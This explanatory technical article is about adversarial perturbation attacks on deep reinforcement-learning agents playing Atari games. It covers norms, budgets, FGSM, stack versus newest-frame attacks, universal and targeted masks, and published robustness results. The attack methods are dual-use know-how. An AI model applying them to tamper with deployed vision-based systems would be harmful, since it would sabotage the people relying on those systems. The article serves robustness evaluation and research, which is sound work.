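# Perturbation norms, budgets and gradient steps in adversarial attacks on Atari agents

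## Atari agents, small input changes and lost score

An adversarial attack on an Atari agent tests the robustness of a neural network that plays video games, using pictures of the screen to choose its moves. A researcher adds a small, computed change to those pictures, without altering the game or the network, and records how many points the agent loses. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) were the first to run such tests on trained agents, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. The Atari tests target the agent's observations, but *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also lists rewards, actions, the policy and the environment as usual targets.

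A very small input change can take an Atari agent from the best possible score to the worst. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested a Pong agent that won all 50 games 21–0. When an attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, the agent lost every game by the same score. Losses are smaller in other tests, partly because researchers set up the attack differently.

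### From frames to an action

Researchers run Atari 2600 games in an emulator and train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a network improves its play from the score alone. Most attack studies use a design that goes back to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). Its input is a frame stack of the last four screens, each in grayscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. The network needs more than one screen because a still picture of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

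The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues has one output for each action the game allows, between 4 and 18 in the games they tried. Pong has six actions, according to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page: do nothing, fire, right, left, and the two directions combined with fire. Each output is a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, though in training it also makes some random moves to explore. The example network in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes four 84 by 84 frames, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and returns one Q-value per action.

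Another family of agents outputs probabilities. The A3C agent, introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), ends in a softmax, which exponentiates each raw output and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. Each result is the probability of selecting one action. A separate output estimates how good the current situation is. A2C is the same method with its parallel workers synchronized. PPO changes the training rule, but in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues used A3C's Atari policy network for both PPO and A2C. Both families use the four-frame input, which *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls canonical.

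A perturbation changes a DQN's action only if it raises another action's Q-value above that of the action the DQN would have chosen. If an agent instead samples its actions from probabilities, a perturbation can make it choose the wrong action slightly more often.

### Perturbations, norms and budgets

The victim is the trained agent under attack, and its weights stay fixed throughout the test. The perturbation is the array of numbers that the attacker adds to the victim's input. Zhang and colleagues specify that the victim acts on the altered picture, while the game continues from its true state. A perturbation that makes a Pong ball appear lower than it is doesn't change the real ball's course.

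In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim's architecture and weights and can use them to compute perturbations. An attacker without that access can still train a separate agent on the same game, compute perturbations for that agent, and use them against the victim. Huang and colleagues also did this, with weaker effect.

Without a size limit the test would be trivial, since the attacker could blank the screen. A norm turns the whole perturbation into one number for its size, and the budget, written epsilon, is the largest size allowed. Three norms are in common use. L-infinity is the largest single change, L2 is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares), and L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. Take a picture of only four pixels, with values 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80, and two ways to perturb it:

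| Perturbation | Resulting pixels | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03, 0, −0.04, 0 | 0.23, 0.50, 0.46, 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| +0.02, −0.02, +0.02, −0.02 | 0.22, 0.48, 0.52, 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

For the upper row, the L2 norm is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 and the L1 norm is 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07. The norm determines which row is the larger perturbation, so a budget is usable only if its norm is stated. An L-infinity budget of 0.03 allows the lower row but not the upper one, and an L1 budget of 0.075 does the reverse.

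*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's problem in two ways. The attacker either fixes a budget and looks for the allowed input that changes the network's output most, or looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the output at all. Most Atari papers use a fixed budget. Zhang and colleagues define the allowed inputs as a ball around the true input, with the budget as its radius. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) keeps that definition and requires every reported attack to stay inside the ball.

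### The input gradient and the attack loss

To use a perturbation budget well, the attacker needs to know which pixels matter and in which direction to change them. The input gradient provides this by giving, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets slightly brighter. The loss is a chosen number that the network's output determines. The attacker uses the same calculus as training, but adjusts the picture instead of the weights, which stay fixed.

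Suppose the four-pixel picture has the gradient 3, −1, 0.5 and 0. Brightening the leftmost pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. Darkening its neighbour by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.01, and changing the rightmost pixel by the same amount has almost no effect. These figures are approximate because the slope can change as the pixel values change.

The small effects add up over the 28,224 inputs of a real frame stack. Suppose the loss has a slope of either +0.05 or −0.05 (an invented figure) with respect to each input. If the attacker moves every input by 0.001 in the direction that raises the loss, the loss rises by about 28,224 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 1.4. If each input moves by 0.001 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the loss typically changes by only about 0.008, smaller by a factor of √28,224 = 168.

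In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an A2C agent playing Pong kept its perfect score of 21 under random noise with a budget of 0.008. At the same budget, its score fell to −21 under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the perturbation from a single gradient. On Space Invaders, with a budget of 0.014, random noise also lowered the score of an A2C agent, from 634 to 459. FGSM lowered it to between 80 and 183, depending on the loss it used.

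The remaining ingredient is the loss itself. An attack on an image classifier can use the correct label, but nobody has labelled Atari frames with correct moves. Huang and colleagues assumed that the victim plays well and treated its own preferred action on the clean input as the right answer. Their loss is the cross-entropy against that action:

J = −log p(a*)

Here a* is the action with the highest probability on the clean input, and p(a*) is the probability the network gives it on the input being evaluated. Raising J makes the victim less likely to choose a*.

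A3C, A2C and PPO already output the action probabilities needed to compute the attack, but a DQN outputs Q-values. Its policy assigns probability 1 to the action with the highest Q-value and 0 to the rest, and a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes these probabilities. The gradient of this argmax is therefore zero almost everywhere, which gives the attacker no useful information. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by applying a softmax to the Q-values when computing the attack, while the victim still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

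For example, a DQN with three actions might have Q-values of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0 on the clean input, which the softmax converts to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss J is the negative natural logarithm of the first action's probability, or about 0.41. If a perturbation changes the Q-values to 1.4, 1.5 and 0.1, that probability drops to 0.42, J rises to 0.87, and the DQN switches to the second action.

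This remains a standard loss for such attacks, and the testing tool *Gimitest* (2026) also assumes that the victim's policy is optimal when describing it. The assumption is reasonable for a strong agent but doubtful for a weak one, which an attacker might accidentally push towards a better move. More generally, J does not take the score into account, so an attack can succeed by this measure with any action that replaces the original one, whether the new action loses the game or leaves the score unchanged.

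### Why lost score differs from classification error

An image classifier's mistake on one picture has no effect on the next, so an evaluator can perturb a thousand pictures and report the percentage it gets wrong. In a game, as Mnih and colleagues describe it, each action changes the emulator's internal state and the score, so a different action now means different frames later. Its effect on the score may take thousands of time steps to appear. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the compounding of perturbations during play as the main contrast with supervised learning.

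Many changed actions, however, do not lower the score. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Enduro, a racing game where steering left or right matters only when a collision is near. They built a variant of DQN that separately estimates how good the situation is and how much better each action is than the others, and used input gradients to map which pixels each estimate depended on. The estimate for the actions responded strongly to the picture when a car was immediately ahead, and hardly at all on an empty road. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, define the criticality of a state as the extent to which the choice of action there influences the expected return.

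One wrong action at a critical moment can be enough to lose a point. Huang and colleagues show a Pong frame on which their DQN picks a good action from the clean input but a different one from the perturbed input, so it misses the ball and loses the point. Two attacks that each change 5 percent of a Pong agent's actions could therefore lead to very different scores if one changes them while the ball is moving away and the other as it reaches the paddle.

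The proven link between changed actions and lost score is loose. Zhang and colleagues proved that an attack can reduce expected discounted reward by at most a constant times the largest change in action probabilities it can cause in any state. For a DQN, that change is 0 if no allowed perturbation alters any action, and 1 otherwise. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, as in the A3C experiments, the constant is 2 × (1 + 0.99/0.01²) = 19,802. But the discounted rewards then total between −100 and 100, so no attack could lower the total by more than 200 anyway. For a DQN, the bound is therefore informative only when no action can change. Otherwise, the evaluator has to run the agent under attack and measure its score.

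### Measuring the return drop

The return is the total game score that an agent collects in one episode, with no discounting. Evaluators average it over several episodes, because scores vary: Huang and colleagues used ten for each result, Zhang and colleagues fifty. Subtracting the return under attack from the clean return gives the points lost, but 500 points may be a trifle in one game and everything in another. The natural scale is the most the agent could have lost:

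return drop = (clean return − attacked return) / (clean return − lowest possible score)

A return drop of 0 means the attack did not lower the agent's score, and 100 percent means the agent got the lowest score the game allows. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, so an agent that falls from 21 to −10 has lost 31 of a possible 42 points, a return drop of about 74 percent.

Dividing by the clean return alone goes wrong as soon as a game has negative scores:

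| Clean return in Pong | Return under attack | Loss divided by clean return | Return drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | −10 | 148% | 74% |
| 21 | −21 | 200% | 100% |
| 5 | −10 | 300% | 58% |
| −5 | −10 | −100% | 31% |

By the simple ratio, the agent that starts at 5 appears to be hurt twice as much as the one that starts at 21 and falls to the same score, although it loses less than half as many points. The ratio changes sign for the agent that starts at −5, so a successful attack looks like an improvement. The two measures give the same result in games whose lowest score is zero. For example, the random noise on Space Invaders caused a 28 percent drop (175/634) by either measure.

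Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, calls the normalised drop in score "impact". In her Pong results, image-compression artifacts lowered the agent's score to −19.4, with a reported impact of 0.962, which equals (21 + 19.4)/42.

An agent can perform poorly and still have a small return drop. Zhang and colleagues built a three-state toy environment in which the policy that scores best without an attack gets zero reward when attacked. A policy that acts at random has a return drop of zero there because it ignores its input. Evaluators therefore need to publish the clean return beside the drop.

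### What an evaluator has to fix

Before a return drop means anything to another researcher, the evaluator has to settle and report several things:

1. which version of the picture the attacker changes: the raw color screen, a single preprocessed frame or the whole stack;
2. which norm limits the change (the *RoAd-RL* (2026) library, for one, applies L-infinity to all agents with discrete actions, which includes Atari agents);
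3. how large the budget is, on what pixel scale, and whether the altered values survive rounding to the 256 levels of an 8-bit image;
4. how many gradient steps compute the perturbation: one in FGSM, several in projected gradient descent (PGD);
5. whether a stronger attack with the same budget would have cost the victim more;
6. how many frames of the episode the attacker perturbs, and how much perturbation that amounts to in total.

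## Where in the input pipeline the budget applies

An Atari screen goes through several conversions before it reaches the victim's network, and an attacker can perturb it before, between or after them. A budget of 0.01 means something different at each point because the conversions change the number of values. The access an attacker needs also differs, because some attacks have to change frames that the agent has already stored.

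### From the color screen to the frame stack

The emulator draws 60 color screens per second. Each is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, for a total of 210 × 160 × 3 = 100,800 values. The agent doesn't choose a new action for every screen. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, follow the usual practice of choosing an action at every fourth screen and repeating it in between, which leaves 4/60 = 0.067 seconds between decisions. Before each decision, the standard pipeline does the following:

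1. It compares the last two screens and keeps the larger of each pair of values. The Atari 2600 could draw only a few moving objects at once, so some games show certain objects only on even screens and others only on odd ones. Taking the maximum keeps all of them visible. The result still has 100,800 values.
2. It converts the colors to grayscale with a weighted average, typically 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. This leaves 210 × 160 = 33,600 values.
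3. It shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 values. Each new pixel is an average over an area 2.5 old pixels high and 1.9 wide.
4. It rounds each value to a whole number from 0 to 255 and stores it in one byte. A training memory of a million frames then takes about 7 gigabytes, instead of 28 with ordinary four-byte decimals.
5. It divides by 255 when the network needs the frame, so that the values run from 0 to 1.
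6. It stacks the newest frame with the three before it, for 28,224 values. Neighbouring frames in the stack are four screens apart, so the stack covers the last 12/60 = 0.2 seconds of play.

Implementations vary in the details. Some convert to grayscale before taking the maximum, and some cut away part of the screen before shrinking it.

### Three places to add the perturbation

An attacker who perturbs the raw color screen works between the emulator and the preprocessing. This is the closest match to tampering with a camera or a video cable. Each screen has 100,800 values the attacker can change, and two screens count towards each decision. To compute the perturbation, the attacker has to backpropagate through the preprocessing as well as the network. The averaging steps multiply the gradient by their weights, and the maximum passes it to whichever of the two screens is brighter at that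 point.

An attacker can instead perturb the newest frame after preprocessing but before the agent stores it. This gives the attacker 7,056 values to change per decision. The agent reuses the perturbed frame in its next three decisions.

The third option is to perturb the whole stack just before it enters the network. The attacker can change 28,224 values at every decision, but three quarters of them belong to frames that the agent received earlier.

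### An L-infinity budget carries through

Suppose an attacker may change each value on the raw screen by at most ε. None of the preprocessing steps that combine values can make this change larger. For the maximum, let a and b be the clean values on two successive screens, and e and f the changes to them:

|max(a + e, b + f) − max(a, b)| ≤ max(|e|, |f|) ≤ ε

If neither value rises by more than ε, the larger one can't either, and the same is true for falling. For grayscale, the largest possible change occurs when all three colors move by ε in the same direction:

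|0.299e₁ + 0.587e₂ + 0.114e₃| ≤ (0.299 + 0.587 + 0.114) × ε = ε

Shrinking also averages pixels, so the same argument applies as long as the weights are positive and add up to 1, as they do in area averaging and linear interpolation. Bicubic interpolation uses some negative weights and can overshoot. Stacking puts frames side by side without changing their values. With area averaging or linear interpolation, an L-infinity budget of 0.01 on the raw screen therefore limits the change in every value in the stack to 0.01, apart from the effect of 8-bit rounding.

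The reverse doesn't hold, because some changes within ε to a preprocessed frame can't be produced by changes within ε to the screen. For example, an attacker may want to brighten one row of the frame by ε and darken the next by ε. These two rows cover five rows of the screen, and the middle one counts half towards each. If the attacker brightens two screen rows by ε, darkens two by ε and leaves the middle one unchanged, the frame rows change by only 2ε/2.5 = 0.8ε. Converting color to grayscale can also limit the change. A pixel with some red but no green or blue can only get darker through its red value, so its gray value can fall by at most 0.299ε.

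Taking the maximum over two screens adds another limit. Where the two screens are the same, an attacker can brighten the result by brightening either one, but can darken it only by darkening both. An attacker who changes the preprocessed frame directly faces none of these limits. A victim that keeps its action under every allowed change to the newest frame would therefore also keep it under every allowed change to the screen, but a successful attack on the frame may not be possible through the screen.

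### L2 and L1 budgets do not

L2 and L1 norms add up contributions from all the values, so they depend on how many values there are. The table shows what happens if an attacker brightens every value on both screens by 0.01 and nothing reaches its upper limit:

| Point in the pipeline | Number of values | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color screen | 100,800 | 0.01 | 3.17 | 1,008 |
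| Grayscale screen | 33,600 | 0.01 | 1.83 | 336 |
| Preprocessed frame | 7,056 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 70.6 |
| Stack of four such frames | 28,224 | 0.01 | 1.68 | 282 |

The network receives the same picture in every row, but the L2 norm varies by a factor of almost four and the L1 norm by a factor of 14. An L2 budget of 1 allows a uniform change of 0.003 on the color screen, 0.012 on a single preprocessed frame and 0.006 on the stack.

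There is also no fixed conversion factor, because the effect depends on the perturbation's pattern. Taking the maximum of two screens can increase a perturbation's L2 norm. Suppose two successive screens are identical, and the attacker brightens one value by 0.1 on the first screen and a different value by 0.1 on the second. Each screen has a perturbation of 0.1 in all three norms. The maximum keeps both changes, so the L2 norm rises to about 0.14 and the L1 norm to 0.2, while the L-infinity norm stays at 0.1.

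Cropping matters for the same reason. A perturbation outside the crop has no effect on the agent, but it still uses up part of an L2 or L1 budget. It doesn't use up any of an L-infinity budget, which limits each pixel separately.

### Five time steps of a stack attack

Even with an L-infinity budget, attacking the stack is different from attacking one frame after another. Call the successive preprocessed frames A, B, C and so on. Take one pixel in frame D with a clean value of 0.40, and let the budget be 0.01. The attacker computes a new perturbation for the whole stack at each step (the resulting pixel values are invented):

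| Step | Frames in the stack, oldest to newest | The pixel in frame D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 0.41 |
| 2 | B, C, D, E | 0.39 |
| 3 | C, D, E, F | 0.39 |
| 4 | D, E, F, G | 0.41 |
| 5 | E, F, G, H | no longer in the stack |

Frame D stays in the stack for four steps and moves from the newest position to the oldest. The network has separate weights for each position, and the other frames change too, so the gradient for the same pixel can change sign from one step to the next. At step 2 the agent has already received frame D with this pixel at 0.41. To change it to 0.39, the attacker has to alter the stored frame in the agent's memory.

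An attack limited to the newest frame can't revise a pixel at later steps. If it sets a pixel in frame D to 0.41 at step 1, the pixel keeps that value until frame D drops out of the stack. At step 2 the attacker can change only frame E, while B, C and D keep their perturbations from earlier steps, which may not suit the new situation. Over the five steps, the attacker chooses 5 × 28,224 = 141,120 values when perturbing the whole stack and 5 × 7,056 = 35,280 when perturbing only the newest frame.

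In the previous section's example, each input had a slope of 0.05 and moved by 0.001, so an attack on all 28,224 values raised the loss by 1.4. With the same slopes, an attack on the newest frame alone would raise it by about 0.35, plus or minus the effect of the older perturbations.

The perturbation can also exceed the budget if the code writes the perturbed stack back into memory and perturbs it again at the next step, because the changes can add up. A pixel in frame D could go from 0.40 to 0.41, 0.42, 0.43 and finally 0.44, a change of four times the stated budget. Starting the attack from the clean stack at each step keeps every version of the frame within 0.01 of the original. An evaluator can catch the error by comparing each perturbed frame with the clean one at every step.

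### Attacking observations instead of memory

Huang and colleagues applied FGSM to the network's whole input, a stack of frames. In *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) argued that attacking the whole stack amounts to manipulating the agent's memory, which goes beyond the usual white-box assumption of knowing the weights. They also warned that, depending on the implementation, the overlap between stacks can push a frame's perturbation past its stated limit.

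Their alternative computes the gradient only for the newest observation and treats the older ones as already perturbed. They used trained agents, both DQN and an improved variant called Rainbow, on Space Invaders, Pong, Air Raid and HERO, and averaged the results over five agents per game. Although they call the observations raw, they attacked them in grayscale, so the perturbation enters after the color conversion and before stacking. They gave budgets in gray levels on a scale from 0 to 255 and clipped the perturbed observations to that range.

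Perturbing only the newest frame was enough for the attack to work. On Space Invaders, a budget of 0.1 gray levels (0.0004 on the 0–1 scale) cut Rainbow's return by more than half. At 0.2 gray levels (0.0008), Rainbow scored no better than an agent that acts at random. The same budget was generally enough for both kinds of agent in the other games. These changes are smaller than one 8-bit level, so the attack works only if nothing rounds the frame to whole levels afterwards.

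Hussenot and colleagues also tried a constant mask, a single perturbation that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every frame. They built the mask from the sum of the gradients over all steps of an episode recorded without an attack. They scaled the L2 limit so that size 1 means the same Euclidean length as changing every pixel by one gray level. With this limit, a mask of size 1 was enough to bring Rainbow down to random play on Space Invaders, and other games needed about 1.5. These sizes are five to eight times the budget of the attack that computes a new perturbation for each frame. Masks with an L-infinity limit had little effect on Rainbow on Space Invaders.

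The paper's main aim, however, was to control the victim's choices, so the researchers built a separate mask for each action and added the one for the action they wanted. Each frame's mask depends on the action the attacker wanted at that moment, so the attacker can't know in advance which masks will be on the three older frames. The researchers therefore added random noise of up to 50 gray levels to the older frames while optimizing each mask, so that it would work whichever masks those frames had.

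These masks made a DQN take Rainbow's preferred action more than 95 percent of the time, and the DQN's return rose to Rainbow's level. By the definition in the previous section, this successful attack has a negative return drop. The masks were much larger than the other perturbations. One mask for Space Invaders changed a pixel by as much as 75 gray levels, or 0.29 on the 0–1 scale.

The stack attack is useful for worst-case evaluation because, under an L-infinity budget, it can produce every perturbation that a newest-frame attack can, and many more. If no stack perturbation changes the victim's actions, no newest-frame perturbation will either. But a large drop in return under a stack attack doesn't show that an attacker who can only alter incoming frames could cause the same drop.

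### Perturbations computed in advance

Tekgul and colleagues raised the same memory problem, that the agent may already have stored clean copies of the older frames by the time an attacker has computed a perturbation for the whole stack. They also thought that computing a new gradient at every step was too slow. Their solution was a universal perturbation, which the attacker computes before the game and adds to any input.

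The attacker first records one episode and keeps the states in which the choice of action seems to matter most, judging by how much the softmax of the Q-values varies between actions. The attacker then goes through these states one by one, and if the current perturbation doesn't change the victim's action, finds the smallest addition that does, adds it, and cuts the result back to the budget. The search ends when the perturbation changes the action in 95 percent of the recorded states, or after a set number of rounds.

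Of the two versions, only UAP-O solves the memory problem. UAP-S uses the same four masks for every stack, one for each position. A frame therefore gets the fourth mask when it is new, the third mask one step later, and so on, so the attacker still has to rewrite stored frames. UAP-O uses one mask for all positions, so once the attacker has added it to a new frame, that frame can stay unchanged for the next three steps.

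Tekgul and colleagues tested both on DQN, A2C and PPO agents playing Pong, Breakout and Freeway. They added the perturbations to preprocessed frames, with L-infinity budgets of up to 0.01, and averaged each result over ten episodes. These are the returns of the DQN agents at 0.01, with the return drop in brackets:

| Game | No attack | FGSM, new perturbation for each stack | UAP-S, one mask per position | UAP-O, one mask for all frames |
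|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 (100%) | −21.0 (100%) | −19.8 (97%) |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 (100%) | 2.1 (94%) | 4.0 (88%) |

Using the same perturbation on every frame weakened the attack only slightly at a budget of 0.01, but the agents were already close to the lowest possible score there, so the attacks could not differ much. Smaller budgets are more informative. UAP-S cut the return by more than half in every combination of game and agent from 0.004 upwards, while Tekgul and colleagues describe UAP-O as effective from 0.006. Using the same perturbation on every frame thus seems to require a somewhat larger budget.

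The argument about speed is weaker. Against the DQN playing Pong, FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds per step, while adding a precomputed mask took 0.027 milliseconds. Tekgul and colleagues classed FGSM as too slow for real time because the agent responds in 0.4 milliseconds. But by their own figures there are 67 milliseconds between decisions, which is enough time for FGSM. In an ordinary robustness test, speed doesn't matter because the emulator pauses until it receives the next action.

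### Which victims stack frames

An attacker can choose between perturbing the whole stack and perturbing just the newest frame only if the victim stacks frames, and several well-known victims don't. Huang and colleagues used the standard four frames of 84 by 84 pixels. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) attacked an A3C agent on Pong, with frames cropped and shrunk to 42 by 42. They don't mention stacking, so the input appears to be a single frame of 1,764 values.

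Zhang and colleagues trained both their vanilla DQN agents and their robustly trained SA-DQN agents without a frame stack. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also used no frame stack for RADIAL, a training method that penalizes overlap between the ranges that different actions' outputs can reach under perturbation. They describe the input as a single 84 by 84 crop of the grayscale screen.

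| Study | Victim's input | Number of input values | Values the attacker can choose separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | four frames, 84 × 84 | 28,224 | 28,224 |
| Hussenot and colleagues | four frames, 84 × 84 | 28,224 | 7,056 |
| Tekgul and colleagues, UAP-O | four frames, 84 × 84 | 28,224 | 7,056 |
| Kos and Song | one frame, 42 × 42 | 1,764 | 1,764 |
| Zhang and colleagues | one frame, 84 × 84 | 7,056 | 7,056 |
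| Oikarinen and colleagues | one frame, 84 × 84 | 7,056 | 7,056 |

In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) attacked the released SA-DQN and RADIAL agents. They call those agents' single-frame set-ups simpler versions of the traditional Atari configuration, which they used for their own agents. They add that SA-DQN chooses from six actions (four in Pong), while the original environments have 18 (six in Pong). They think both simplifications can make robust training easier, because there are fewer inputs to protect and fewer wrong actions to rule out.

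The agent may not need some of the missing actions. Kos and Song checked Pong's six actions by hand and found only three different effects: the paddle moves up, moves down or stays put. In the full set, a perturbation can therefore replace an action with another that has the same effect. This counts as a changed action but can't lose the agent a point.

Differences in input are easy to miss when comparing agents. Tekgul and colleagues downloaded SA-DQN agents and listed their returns under attack next to those of their own undefended DQNs. The undefended agents take four frames as input and the SA-DQN agents take one, so the two groups differ in input as well as training. UAP-S and UAP-O are also the same attack on the single-frame agents, because there is only one frame to perturb.

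### What a single frame hides

Single-frame agents can play as well as four-frame agents in Pong and Freeway, even though a single frame hides motion. Without attacks, the single-frame vanilla DQNs of Zhang and colleagues scored 21 in Pong and 34 in Freeway, the same as the four-frame DQNs of Tekgul and colleagues.

There are several possible explanations. A fast-moving object can leave a double image when the pipeline takes the maximum of two screens, which shows its line of movement but not its direction. The positions of the paddles also give hints about what happened just before. Both games may also be easy enough to play well without knowing the motion, which may not be true of other Atari games.

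It is less clear whether a single frame makes a victim harder to attack. One argument is that it gives the attacker a quarter as many values to change as a stack of four frames. If the loss were equally steep in every input value, the attacker could raise it by only a quarter as much with the same L-infinity budget. The attacker also has no older frames to alter, and so can't use them to make the ball seem to move in a different direction.

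But the slopes may differ, because a network that relies on a single frame may respond more strongly to each pixel in it. It also has no older frames to use when that frame is misleading. And if one frame leaves the right move uncertain, the Q-values of two actions may be close together, so a tiny perturbation can reverse their order.

The published results don't settle whether a single-frame input makes an agent more or less vulnerable. The undefended DQN of Zhang and colleagues had a single-frame input and lost every Pong game under attack, but Oikarinen and colleagues found that an undefended A3C agent with a single-frame input held up far better. They attribute the difference to max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small area of the picture, and to the greater randomness of A3C's training.

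Robustly trained agents may be harder to attack when they take a single frame as input. Sun and colleagues attacked SA-DQN, a single-frame agent, on the game BankHeist with a budget of 1/255, and none of their attacks lowered its return of 1,237 by more than 4 points. They also applied the same style of robust training to an A2C agent with four stacked frames. At the same budget, their strongest attack lowered that agent's return by 19 percent, from 1,029 to 836. However, the two agents also use different learning algorithms, and SA-DQN has fewer actions to choose from, so the gap could have other causes.

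None of these papers trains the same agent with and without stacking. A clean test would train both versions with the same action set and attack the four-frame agent twice, once through the whole stack and once through only the newest frame. The newest-frame attack would let the attacker change 7,056 values, the same number as on the single-frame agent, so any remaining difference in how far the return drops would come from the victim rather than from the number of values the attacker can change.

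## Choosing a norm and converting between L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets

After an evaluator chooses which values the attacker can change, the norm determines how the attacker can distribute the change among them. An L-infinity budget allows tiny changes to every pixel, while an L1 budget can also allow large changes to a few pixels. A victim can therefore do well under one norm and badly under another. Papers also use epsilon for different quantities, so budgets with the same epsilon can differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

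### The best single step under each norm

The attacker wants the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. For small changes, the rise is approximately the sum, over all inputs, of each input's slope times its change:

J(x + η) − J(x) ≈ g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + g_dη_d

Here x is the clean input, η the perturbation, g the input gradient and d the number of input values. Linearising the loss, which means replacing it with a straight-line estimate, makes the problem solvable by hand, with a different solution for each norm.

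Under an L-infinity budget of ε, every pixel has its own allowance, and using it takes nothing away from the others. The attacker therefore moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

η = ε × sign(g), with a gain of ε × (|g₁| + … + |g_d|)

This is the original form of FGSM, and the sign in its name is the sign of the gradient.

Under an L2 budget of r, all pixels draw on one shared allowance. The norm squares each change, so concentrating the whole perturbation on one pixel is expensive, but moving insensitive pixels is a waste. The best compromise is to change each pixel in proportion to its slope. The perturbation is the gradient itself, rescaled to length r:

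η = r × g / ‖g‖₂, with a gain of r × ‖g‖₂

Here ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the gradient.

Under an L1 budget of b, changing any pixel by 0.01 uses the same amount of the budget, however much that pixel has already changed. The attacker therefore gains most, b × max|gᵢ|, by using the whole budget on the pixel with the steepest slope. But pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, so in practice the attacker pushes the steepest pixel to white or black, depending on the sign of its slope, then the next steepest, and so on until the budget runs out.

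The four-pixel picture from earlier, with values 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80 and gradient 3, −1, 0.5 and 0, shows the difference:

| Norm and budget | Best perturbation | First-order gain |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.01 | +0.01, −0.01, +0.01, 0 | 0.01 × 4.5 = 0.045 |
| L2, 0.02 | +0.0187, −0.0062, +0.0031, 0 | 0.02 × 3.20 = 0.064 |
| L1, 0.04 | +0.04, 0, 0, 0 | 0.04 × 3 = 0.12 |

With an L1 budget of 1, the attacker can't use the whole budget on the leftmost pixel, because that pixel can rise only from 0.20 to 1, which uses 0.8. The attacker uses the remaining 0.2 to darken its neighbour from 0.50 to 0.30. The gain is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, instead of the 3 that the formula without pixel limits gives.

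### One epsilon for three norms

The budgets in the table follow a rule from Huang and colleagues, who wanted to compare the norms at a common epsilon. Their reference point is a perturbation that changes every input by exactly ε. Each norm gets the budget that this uniform perturbation would use up:

- L-infinity: ε
- L2: √(d × ε²) = ε√d
- L1: d × ε

For their four-frame stacks, d is 28,224 and √d is 168. At ε = 0.001, the L-infinity attacker may change each value by up to 0.001, the L2 attacker has a radius of 0.168, and the L1 attacker has a budget of 28.2. The L1 budget is enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white, counting a pixel separately in each of the four frames.

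Under this rule, ε is also the share of inputs that the L1 attacker can move across their full range. That is one input in a thousand at ε = 0.001 and one in a hundred at ε = 0.01. The L2 attacker cannot make such a change at ε = 0.001, because turning 28 pixels from black to white has an L2 length of √28 = 5.3, more than 30 times the radius of 0.168.

### The 2017 comparison of norms

Huang and colleagues ran the one-step attack under all three norms on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents with DQN, A3C and TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a predecessor of PPO that limits how far each training update can change the agent's behavior. All agents used the same network design apart from the output, so differences in input don't affect the comparison between algorithms.

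For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting weights. They kept up to three that scored within 80 percent of the maximum over the last ten training iterations. For some combinations, such as Seaquest with A3C, only one agent qualified. They then attacked the agents at several values of ε, with ten episodes per result.

Every combination of game and algorithm was vulnerable. In many cases the L-infinity attack cut the return by at least half at ε = 0.001, a change so small that rounding to 8-bit pixel values would erase it. DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others, especially to L-infinity attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. At equal ε, however, the L1 attack caused the largest drops in return.

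The L1 attack also depended least on knowledge of the target agent. L1 perturbations computed on an agent trained with a different algorithm were nearly as effective as a white-box attack for most games and algorithms. One likely reason is that they change the few pixels that any agent needs to play well.

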